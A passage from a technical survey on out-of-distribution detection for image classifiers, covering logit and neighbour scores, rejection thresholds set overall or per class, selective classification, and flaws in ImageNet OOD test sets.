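Comparing an input with individual examples avoids the problem of several patterns within a class. The October 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* does this with logit vectors. Its plain version uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example. Its class-conditioned version also finds the k-th nearest example within each class separately, and computes

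score = distance to the k-th neighbour overall + smallest class distance − mean of the other class distances

A higher score means a less familiar input. If an input has an overall distance of 1 and class distances of 1, 6 and 8, it scores 1 + 1 − 7 = −5. An input with an overall distance of 4 and class distances of 4, 4 and 8 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, because it is both further from the data and less clearly tied to one class. MahaVar also counts one small distance and many large ones as a sign of a familiar input, but it measures the distances in feature space.

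The experiments used only 5,000 training images. The digit classifier was a small network trained from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are mean AUROCs over four OOD sets.

| Score | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 79.4% | 90.5% |
| MaxLogit | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 81.8% |
| Class-conditioned neighbours | 94.0% | 90.3% |

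Conditioning on class raised the neighbour score by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10, but this only brought it level with entropy and MaxLogit, which need no stored examples. On digits, both neighbour scores performed much better than the simpler ones.

The same paper also trained Bayesian versions of the networks, which keep a distribution over the weights, and averaged the logits over 500 networks sampled from that distribution. With these averaged logits, MaxLogit and the class-conditioned score both reached 96.4% on digits, and MaxLogit led by 92.6% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10. The full logit vector therefore helped a lot when the logits were unreliable, as in the earlier digit result, but made little difference once they improved.

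A related option is to model the distribution of logit vectors within each class and score an input by the likelihood of its logit vector. One figure in the paper shows the potential benefit, using a picture of clothing that the digit classifier labels as a 2. Its logit for 2 is ordinary, but its logits for 0 and 8 are unusual for a real 2, so the likelihood of the whole vector is much lower than the likelihood of the top logit alone. The paper doesn't test this method as a detector.

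The obvious model is a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c for each class, which gives

ln p(z|c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ ln det Σ_c + constant

This is a Mahalanobis distance on the logits, plus a term for how widely the class spreads. With ten classes, each covariance has 55 distinct entries and is easy to estimate. With 1,000 classes, it has 500,500, far too many to estimate from the ImageNet images in each class, so the classes would have to share one covariance, as in the Mahalanobis detector. The Gaussian shape is only approximate. For the Bayesian digit network, statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for the true-class logit of every digit, though the departure was slight for some digits.

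### Isolation forests on the softmax vector

General-purpose outlier detectors can learn which softmax vectors are typical without explicit templates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) uses an *isolation forest*. Each tree repeatedly picks a random entry of the vector and splits the examples at a random value. Unusual vectors tend to end up alone after fewer splits than vectors in a dense cluster, so a low average number of splits across the trees marks an outlier. Because each split uses the softmax value for one class, the forest can in principle learn which combinations of classes go together.

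Diers and Pigorsch fitted the forest to the softmax vectors of held-out ID images. They also trained a supervised detector, a gradient boosting classifier, to separate those vectors from those of food photographs. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six other OOD sets.

| ID dataset | Classes | MSP | Isolation forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
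| Cassava leaf diseases | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Car models | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Mean | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On average, the forest matched MSP on AUROC but had a worse FPR95 (56% against 51%). It failed almost completely on CIFAR-100, where it accepted 94% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, while MSP accepted 50%. Diers and Pigorsch used the default settings of the scikit-learn software library, which build each tree from 256 examples. For CIFAR-100, that is fewer than three per class, too few to learn a hundred patterns. But the forest beat MSP on the car classifier, which has even more classes, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation.

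On car models, the supervised gradient boosting detector reached 0.99 from the same softmax vectors on which MSP reached 0.66, which shows how much evidence these vectors can contain. However, the detector learned from examples of OOD vectors, and without the car dataset its average lead over MSP shrinks to about 0.015. The networks were also trained with label smoothing, which teaches a classifier to spread a fixed share of the probability, here a fifth, evenly over the classes. This may make the small entries more regular, and thus more useful, than those of an ordinary classifier.

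Isolation forests did much worse in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2019 experiments on classifiers that assign several labels to one image. With classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9% and the isolation forest 46.3%, which is below chance. On MS-COCO the figures were 90.3% and 41.4%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, reached 68.4% on PASCAL VOC and 70.2% on MS-COCO, better than the forest but far worse than MaxLogit.

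Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted the forest to logits, probabilities or features, and multi-label classifiers have no softmax vector. The result is therefore weak evidence against forests fitted to softmax vectors, but it does show how a search for outliers can go wrong. Photographs with several objects produce many different combinations of labels, and a forest isolates rare combinations quickly. An unfamiliar image that activates no label strongly may sit in a denser region than a familiar street scene with a bus, a dog and a bicycle.

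## Setting the rejection threshold, overall or class by class

To turn a score into a decision, the builder needs a threshold τ. The usual method requires only ID inputs that were not used to train the classifier or fit the detector. The builder scores these inputs, sorts the scores and sets τ so that a tolerable share, often 5%, falls below it. With 1,000 distinct scores at 5%, τ is the 51st lowest, and the detector rejects the 50 inputs below it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that ID data is enough to choose a false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against missed OOD inputs would require OOD data.

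### How close the rejection rate comes to 5%

The held-out inputs are only a sample, so the rejection rate on new ID inputs will differ somewhat from the target. Suppose there are 200 held-out scores and τ is the tenth lowest. The detector then rejects just under 5% of new ID inputs on average over all possible samples of 200, but any one sample has about a 45% chance of giving a true rate above 5%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier work for guaranteeing only the average rate.

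*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) instead lowers the threshold until the rejection rate on new ID inputs stays within the target with a chosen probability. For a 90% chance of rejecting at most 5% of these inputs, τ must be the sixth lowest of the 200 scores, which rejects only 2.5% of the sample. With 1,000 scores, the detector can reject 4% of the sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so a builder can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

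These guarantees assume that new ID inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. *AgriSense* (2026), which classifies plant images into 38 classes, sets its MSP threshold at the fifth percentile of its validation scores and warns that this threshold may accept fewer than 95% of new ID inputs.

Using the same data to fit the detector and set its threshold can cause a much larger error. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that uses Mahalanobis distance to filter out false detections. Its developers computed the reference statistics from correctly detected coughs in the validation set, then tuned the threshold on the same set. The mean distance was 30.8 for those coughs but 44.7 for real coughs in the test set. The chosen threshold of 39.5 therefore rejected many real coughs, and F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% to 34.3%. The distance still separated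 real coughs from false detections with an AUROC of 86%, so the threshold was the main problem.

### Tuning the threshold on OOD examples

A builder could also collect some OOD inputs and pick the threshold that best separates them from ID inputs. Suppose ID inputs all score above 0.80 and the collected OOD inputs are random noise, scoring below 0.50. A threshold of 0.60 then makes no errors on these inputs. If users later send photographs of new classes, with scores spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.85, the detector accepts all of them. A threshold of 0.80 would have rejected three quarters of them without rejecting any ID inputs.

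Benchmarks often hide this problem because they let the threshold change from one OOD set to the next, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) tuned detectors on one outlier set and tested them on others. Average accuracy was only 60% to 78%, and the usual evaluation with a single outlier set had been too optimistic.

A threshold set on ID data has the same false-alarm rate whatever OOD inputs arrive, but it doesn't control how many of them are accepted. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a cosine-similarity threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the images from sources that benchmarks traditionally use as far-OOD.

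### One threshold or one per class

Suppose a classifier assigns 800 of 1,000 held-out ID inputs to class A and 200 to class B, and is usually less confident about B. A single threshold that rejects 5% of all inputs can reject a much larger share of the inputs assigned to B than of those assigned to A.

| | Rejected from A | Rejected from B | Rejected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 8 of 800 (1%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 50 (5%) |
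| One threshold per class | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

To set class thresholds, the builder groups the held-out inputs by predicted class and applies the 5% rule within each group. This requires one number per class, far fewer than a class template requires.

With a single threshold, the overall rejection rate also depends on how common each class is. If the classifier later assigns half of all ID inputs to B, the single threshold rejects 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11% of them. The class thresholds still reject 5% if the scores within each group stay the same.

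However, each class threshold depends on fewer examples than a single overall threshold does. A 5% rejection rate estimated from n inputs has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / n), which is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, 1.5 for 200 and 3 for 50. B's true rejection rate could easily be 3.5% or 6.5%, and the rate for a class with 50 examples could easily be 2% or 8%. For a 90% chance of rejecting at most 5% of a class, the builder needs at least 45 examples of it, and with only 45, τ has to be the lowest score among them.

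Class thresholds also change which OOD inputs the detector accepts. Lowering B's threshold to accept 32 more ID inputs also admits some OOD inputs that the classifier labels B. Raising A's threshold has the opposite effect. If the classifier labels most OOD inputs B, the detector will miss more of them than before.

### The 2021 study of class-wise thresholds

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two schemes on seven trained classifiers. They tested MSP, MaxLogit, the energy score, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and two detectors fitted to the logits (one using nearest neighbours, the other a support vector machine). They set all thresholds with a target of accepting 95% of ID inputs. The table gives results for MaxLogit, with the single threshold first and the class thresholds second.

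| Training data and network | Classes | Acceptance in the worst class | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10 | 91.2% / 94.9% | 39% / 42% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 43 | 75.9% / 93.3% | 33% / 35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 100 | 83.8% / 93.9% | 73% / 71% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9% / 90.0% | 57% / 65% |

On ImageNet, the single threshold rejected 27% of the ID images in the worst class. Class thresholds reduced this to 10%, but the detector accepted noticeably more OOD images. On CIFAR-100, class thresholds slightly reduced both the rejection rate in the worst class and the acceptance of OOD images.

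In 1,000 simulations, Guarrera and colleagues also varied class frequency by multiplying the number of test images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10. The false-alarm rate varied under a single threshold but stayed close to 5% under class thresholds. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they report a typical deviation of only about one percentage point. They argue that this still matters because most inputs are ID, and because an attacker could flood the system with inputs from a class that triggers many false alarms.

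These results probably overstate how evenly class thresholds work on new data. On CIFAR-10, acceptance rates under class thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across classes. With 1,000 test images per class, chance alone should produce about 0.7. The much smaller spread suggests that the thresholds were set and tested on the same images.

On ImageNet, the standard deviation across classes under a single threshold was 4.8 points. If the test used the standard 50 images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, leaving about 3.7 for real differences between classes (variances add, and 3.7² + 3.1² is about 4.8²). Estimating each class's threshold from 50 images would also introduce errors of about 3 points, which would remove most of the benefit. Pooling similar classes, or moving each class's threshold only part of the way from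 the overall one toward its own estimate, would reduce these errors.

Class thresholds protect against changes in class frequency but not against changes in the images. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when both can change in any way, finding the right class thresholds requires labelled examples, not just unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Even when only the frequencies change, the protection is approximate, because the detector uses the predicted class rather than the true one. If class B becomes more common, more of the inputs predicted to be A are misclassified Bs, which tend to score lower.

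### Adjusting probabilities for typical confidence

A builder can instead correct the scores and keep a single threshold. *Confident Learning* (2019), a method for finding mislabelled training data, calculates c_k, the average probability that the classifier gives class k on examples labelled k. It uses c_k as the threshold for class k because a single cutoff works poorly when the data are imbalanced or the classifier is more confident on some classes than others. An input counts towards no class if all its probabilities fall below these thresholds, which also helps to filter out images of unknown classes.

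Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt, in *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier*, apply the same averages to OOD detection. They subtract c_k from each probability, add the largest average c̄ to keep the results from going negative, and divide by their sum Z:

adjusted pₖ = (pₖ − cₖ + c̄) / Z

They then compute MSP or entropy from the adjusted vector. Cleanlab's software library includes the adjustment, with entropy as the default score.

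Z is the same for every input because the original probabilities always sum to 1. The adjusted MSP therefore ranks inputs by the largest value of pₖ − cₖ, which is how far a class's probability exceeds its typical level. Suppose the typical confidence is 0.95 for bananas and 0.50 for one species of lizard. A banana prediction at 0.80 is 0.15 below normal, while a lizard prediction at 0.60 is 0.10 above it. Plain MSP ranks the banana as more familiar than the lizard, and the adjusted score reverses that order.

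The adjustment can also hide differences between inputs. The lizard's margin is −0.50 when its probability is 0, so no input can score below −0.50, however low the banana probability is. Banana predictions at 0.40 and 0.30 can therefore get the same score. Using only the predicted class's margin avoids this. That is equivalent to setting each class's threshold the same distance from its typical confidence, so unlike percentile thresholds, it doesn't account for how widely confidence varies within a class.

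Tkachenko and colleagues tested the adjustment with a Swin transformer on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and digit and clothing datasets. In the imbalanced ten-class sets, four classes each had 22% of the training images and the other six had 2% each. They report clear AUROC gains for many dataset pairs. They computed the averages from training images, but held-out images should give more accurate averages, as with class templates.

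### Rare classes

A single threshold works worst for rare classes, which also have the fewest examples for setting their own, a limitation that Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) explain why detectors confuse rare classes with OOD inputs. A network trained on few examples of a class separates that class's features poorly and places them near the decision boundaries, where the network's confidence is low. Distances to such a class are also unstable. In medical imaging, a detector may therefore reject images of a rare disease that the classifier has learned.

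Their remedy is to train three classifiers, one that favours common classes, one that treats all classes equally and one that favours rare classes, along with a fourth component that separates ID from OOD images. They report mean FPR95 reductions of 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on colorectal tissue, compared with earlier methods.

This requires retraining and a set of auxiliary outliers. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) also train on them. According to the second paper, the usual training target for outliers, a uniform softmax vector, works poorly when classes are imbalanced, so its method trains the network to predict a separate outlier class instead. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data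 Distribution* attributes the problem to a bias that differs by class and corrects it during training. A builder who can't retrain the classifier can still use the adjusted probabilities and pooled class thresholds.

### When most rejections are false alarms

How useful a rejection is depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs:

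- it rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495
- it rejects 60% of the 100 OOD inputs, or 60

Only 60 of the 555 rejections, or 11%, are OOD. The detector accepts the other 40 OOD inputs, which make up 0.4% of accepted inputs, compared with 1% of all inputs. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the same detector would reject 450 ID and 600 OOD inputs, so 57% of its rejections would be correct.

Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, 495 of its 595 rejections would still be false alarms. To reduce that share substantially, the builder has to reject fewer ID inputs, which usually means missing more OOD inputs. In the original example, the detector causes 8.25 false alarms for each OOD input it catches. Using it at this threshold is therefore better than accepting everything only if accepting an OOD input does more than 8.25 times as much harm as rejecting an ID input.

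Unlike AUROC and FPR95, average precision depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. Random scores get an average precision about equal to that share. The share was 1.3% in one *AgriSense* comparison and 18.5% in another, so the paper warns against reading the difference in average precision between the two as better detection.

Class frequency can also make one model look better than another at a fixed threshold. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) found an apparent F1 gain of 0.089 for a diabetes classifier when the disease was more common in the test population than in the training population. The gain vanished once the baseline model's threshold was set separately using the original data.

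### Why a better OOD detector can be a worse filter for mistakes

So far, every rejected ID input has counted as a false alarm. But if the goal is to avoid wrong answers, it helps to reject ID inputs that the classifier would misclassify. *Selective classification* means answering only when the answer is likely to be correct, and this aim can conflict with OOD detection.

Suppose a classifier classifies 900 of 1,000 ID inputs correctly, and the system also receives 100 OOD inputs. Two detectors each reject 50 ID inputs.

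| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Mistakes rejected | 40 | 5 |
| OOD inputs rejected | 50 | 60 |
| Correct answers given | 890 | 855 |
| Wrong answers given | 110 | 135 |

The second detector has the better FPR95, at 40% against 50%, but it leaves the system with fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis found that the energy score beat MSP at separating ID from OOD inputs on a ResNet-50, with iNaturalist images as the OOD inputs, mainly because it scored the classifier's mistakes more like its correct predictions. As a result, the mistakes no longer lowered the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The energy score did not separate OOD inputs from correct predictions any better than MSP did.

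*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) similarly reports that MSP was better at filtering mistakes, while disagreement between several versions of a model was more informative about OOD inputs. Mistakes can come from ambiguous images or from gaps in what the model has learned, and MSP reflects both, whereas disagreement reflects only the gaps.

Detectors are also poor at telling misclassified in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs, according to *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024). This is a problem only if the system should respond differently to the two, rather than withhold its answer in both cases.

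Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule when both aims matter. It rejects an input x if

w₁ × (1 − highest class probability) + w₂ × p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) > w₃

The weights sum to 1 and reflect how serious it is to accept a wrong prediction, accept an OOD input or reject an ID input, and how common OOD inputs are. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with a top probability of 0.87 and a density ratio of 0.05 gets 0.078 + 0.015 = 0.093, so the system accepts it. A sled dog at 0.50 with the same ratio gets 0.315, so the system rejects it, although the density ratio alone would miss it. The system also rejects an unfamiliar image at 0.99 with a ratio of 1, which gets 0.306 and which MSP alone would miss.

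### SIRC

*SIRC*, short for "softmax information retaining combination", joins two scores without needing OOD data. Xia and Bouganis designed it to keep MSP's ability to find mistakes and use a second score only when that score is unusually low:

SIRC(x) = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is MSP or negated entropy, and S₁max is its maximum value, which is 1 for MSP. Xia and Bouganis compute S₂ from the features, using either the sum of the features' absolute values or ViM's residual with its sign flipped. They then compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S₂ on ID data and set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ.

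For an input with an MSP of 0.90, the score depends on S₂ as follows:

| S₂ | Multiplier | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| At the ID mean | 1 + exp(−3) = 1.05 | −0.105 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 1 + exp(0) = 2 | −0.200 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 1 + exp(2) = 8.39 | −0.839 |

For ordinary values of S₂, the multiplier is close to 1 and SIRC ranks inputs almost as MSP does. Adding the two scores instead would let ordinary variation in S₂ disturb that ranking.

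Because SIRC combines the scores by multiplication, the second score has little effect on very confident predictions. With an MSP of 0.999 and a second score 5 standard deviations below its mean, SIRC is only −0.008, and with an MSP of exactly 1 it is always 0. An OOD input with extreme confidence can therefore pass even if its features are clearly abnormal.

The tests used nine OOD sets and classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with five training runs for each of three network designs. The table gives mean AUROC and FPR95 for ResNet-50. Here both measures compare correct predictions with either mistakes or OOD inputs, so FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

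| Score | Against mistakes | Against OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41% / 52.13% | 91.00% / 43.25% |
| Entropy | 90.07% / 54.05% | 91.81% / 38.24% |
| Energy score | 82.05% / 69.79% | 92.06% / 35.32% |
| ViM | 80.62% / 78.13% | 92.34% / 38.14% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 90.43% / 52.10% | 92.56% / 34.98% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 90.13% / 54.01% | 93.36% / 30.05% |

SIRC kept nearly all of the softmax scores' ability to find mistakes and had the best average results on OOD inputs. But random noise and textures account for 84% of its improvement in FPR95 over entropy alone. On new classes that closely resembled the training classes, SIRC with entropy accepted 58.93% of OOD images, slightly more than the 58.47% accepted with entropy alone. SIRC also did little harm when the second score was useless. On colonoscopy images, where the residual ranked inputs worse than chance, adding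 it to entropy raised FPR95 only from 17.55% to 18.10%. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, had an FPR95 of 44.55% on those images, compared with 14.19% for the energy score alone.

The best choice also depends on the mix of inputs and how serious each kind of error is. Xia and Bouganis found that MSP worked best when the classifier's own mistakes made up most of the risk, and that other scores caught up as OOD inputs became more common or more harmful. Narasimhan and colleagues call SIRC effective but heuristic, since it is not derived from the optimal rule. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still includes SIRC as a baseline.

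Alternatively, Li and colleagues propose separate thresholds for the OOD score and MSP. Their measure, DS-F1, is the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds, where a success is an ID input that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The best classifier by DS-F1 can differ from the best by OOD detection alone. In one of their tests, a CIFAR-100 network trained on images with patches pasted in from other images was better than a conventionally trained one at detecting handwritten digits as OOD. However, it separated its mistakes from its correct predictions less well, and its DS-F1 was lower.

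DS-F1 uses the thresholds that work best on the labelled test inputs, so it measures the best result in hindsight. It also can't be lower than the best F1 from either score alone, so a small gain is weak evidence for adding the second score. A builder has to set both thresholds together. If each rejects 5% of ID inputs on its own, the pair rejects between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the rejected inputs overlap.

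## Testing detectors and choosing one for a given classifier

Published rankings are rarely enough to choose a detector for a given classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that the best ones changed with the network, its training and the size of the shift. Builders therefore have to test the candidates on the classifier their system will use.

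### A test procedure

1. Save the classifier's weights and run every test input through it once. All detectors then score the same features, logits and softmax vectors.
2. Decide which shifts the system should reject. If it should accept blurred or dark photographs of known classes, add some to the ID test set.
3. Split the held-out ID inputs into three parts. Use one to build class profiles and choose settings, another to set thresholds, and the last to measure performance.
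4. Choose at least two near-OOD and two far-OOD test sets, and look through a sample of each for objects from the training classes.
5. Keep the OOD test sets out of every choice of setting. If a detector needs OOD examples for tuning, take them from a different source.
6. Score the same inputs with MSP, a shape score such as entropy or GEN, a class-profile score such as KL Matching, and a feature distance such as *Mahalanobis++*.
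7. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set, with the uncertainty in both.

The comparison in step 6 also helps show where the useful evidence is. If only the distance score improves on MSP, for example, the evidence is probably in the features rather than the softmax vector. If KL Matching does better than entropy, the reason may be that it uses class identity, which can be tested with the sorted version of KL Matching suggested earlier.

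For one fixed classifier, the builder can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. The builder draws a new test set of the same size by picking inputs at random with replacement, recomputes both measures, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. For FPR95, the builder should also redraw the inputs that set the threshold. Small OOD sets give wide intervals. With 400 OOD images and an FPR95 of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points, even if the threshold is exact.

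If the team will retrain the classifier, or wants to claim that one detector is generally better than another, it should repeat the test over several training runs and compare the detectors within each run. Here are invented AUROCs for two detectors:

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90.1% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Second detector | 90.7% | 86.9% | 92.7% | 88.7% | 91.7% | 90.1% |

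The second detector's AUROC is higher in every run, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The average difference is half a point with a standard error of 0.05 points, so the advantage is real, even though each detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of more than 2 points across runs. A builder may still find the advantage too small to matter.

Time per input also matters for many systems. *COMBOOD* points out that research on detectors has largely neglected it.

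### ID objects hidden in ImageNet's OOD sets

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each OOD set commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that contained an object from an ImageNet class.

| OOD set | Images with an ID object |
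|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from a category that overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places includes hayfields, for instance, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

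Hidden ID objects in an OOD test set limit how low FPR95 can go. At the FPR95 threshold, a perfect detector accepts 95% of ID images, so on an OOD test set with 57% ID images its measured FPR95 would be 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. Hidden ID objects also move AUROC towards 50%. If a detector has an AUROC of 90% on truly OOD images and scores the hidden ID images like any other ID images, its measured AUROC on a set with 41.6% ID images would be 0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 90%, or about 73%.

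ID objects in an OOD test set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 60% of the images in the set contain ID objects. A strong detector accepts 95% of those images and 30% of the truly OOD ones, while a weak detector accepts 50% of both. The strong detector's measured FPR95 is 0.57 + 0.12 = 69%, which is worse than the weak detector's 0.30 + 0.20 = 50%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, in front of oranges. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which the evaluation counted as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the evaluation counted this as a successful rejection. Cleaning the test sets helped Mahalanobis distance more than MSP. On Species, it improved FPR95 by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for MSP.

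The problem also affects results reported earlier. GEN's lead over entropy on BiT came entirely from ImageNet-O, where about one image in five contains an ID object.

### NINCO and OpenOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking every image by hand. They did this for *NINCO* ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a transformer's five most likely labels beside each image. They removed any image with a visible or possible ID object. They also released cleaned samples of eleven older test sets.

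The table gives FPR95 averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, so each class counts equally. The first two networks were also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | KL Matching | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 58.0% | 46.5% | 57.2% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 51.1% | 41.1% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 53.8% |
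| BiT, ImageNet only | 78.8% | 81.2% | 68.4% | 83.5% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 72.4% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 85.9% | 69.5% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance had a lower error than MSP on 22 of the 26 classifiers in this comparison. KL Matching beat MSP on 16, and plain Mahalanobis distance beat it on 15. MaxLogit beat MSP on all 9 classifiers pretrained only on ImageNet-21K but on only 3 of the 12 trained on ImageNet alone, so it is a less reliable default for large numbers of classes than the 2019 results suggested.

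An average can hide serious failures on particular classes. The pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance was the best combination overall, but it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, often confusing them with bagels.

NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple artificial images, called *unit tests*, that any good detector should reject. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Many detectors accepted plain black, white or grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce. Adding such images to a test takes a few minutes.

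According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO and SSB-Hard as near-OOD sets for ImageNet, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. This leaves out Places and Species, but many images in SSB-Hard and Textures still contain ID objects. The separate results for NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are therefore easier to interpret than the near-OOD and far-OOD averages.

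### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first released their benchmark in November 2025 and have since revised it. It covers classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet. They trained the TinyImageNet classifiers themselves and took the others from an earlier project, FD-Shifts. Some classifiers are VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch, and the rest are pretrained vision transformers fine-tuned on each dataset. VGG-13 was trained with either the standard loss or one of two modified losses under which it also learned to indicate uncertainty. Each combination had five training runs.

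Eleven of the scores use the logits or probabilities, including MSP, MaxLogit, the energy score, GEN and several kinds of entropy. The other eleven use the features. Some of these are new here:

- *CTM* measures the cosine between the input's features and the class means.
- *fDBD* measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries.
- *PCA reconstruction error* compresses the features to the main directions of the training data and measures what is lost. A kernel version allows curved structure instead of straight directions.

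The benchmark did not include KL Matching among its 22 scores, so it doesn't test class profiles built from softmax vectors. The most similar score it tests is CTM, which compares an input with a typical example of each class, but in feature space.

The OOD inputs came from datasets of scenes, textures and house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far each dataset was from the training data in CLIP's features, then used a clustering algorithm rather than intuition to divide the datasets into near, mid and far groups. House numbers are mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet. The grouping depends on CLIP, and datasets that are close in its features may not be close in those of the classifier under test.

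Their main measure is *AUGRC*, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. The evaluation accepts inputs one at a time, from the most to the least familiar, and records the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. AUGRC averages this share over the whole process, so lower is better. In the OOD tests they include only correctly classified ID inputs, so the OOD inputs are the only errors. If a share f of the inputs is OOD, this gives

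AUGRC = f(1 − f)(1 − AUROC) + f²/2

On any one test set, AUGRC therefore ranks the scores exactly as AUROC does.

They then ranked the scores within each test condition so that one dataset with large differences would not dominate the result. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, and pairwise tests to identify the top group, which is the best score and any others that did not differ significantly from it or from each other. They didn't adjust the main pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. When they made the adjustment as a check, every top group kept its members but some could gain new ones, so a score's presence in a top group is stronger evidence than its absence.

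| What the score had to detect | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own mistakes | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | energy score, MaxLogit, often NNGuide | no clear leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy score | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, its residual alone, pNML |

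(*pNML* scores an input by how freely the last layer could fit any label to it.)

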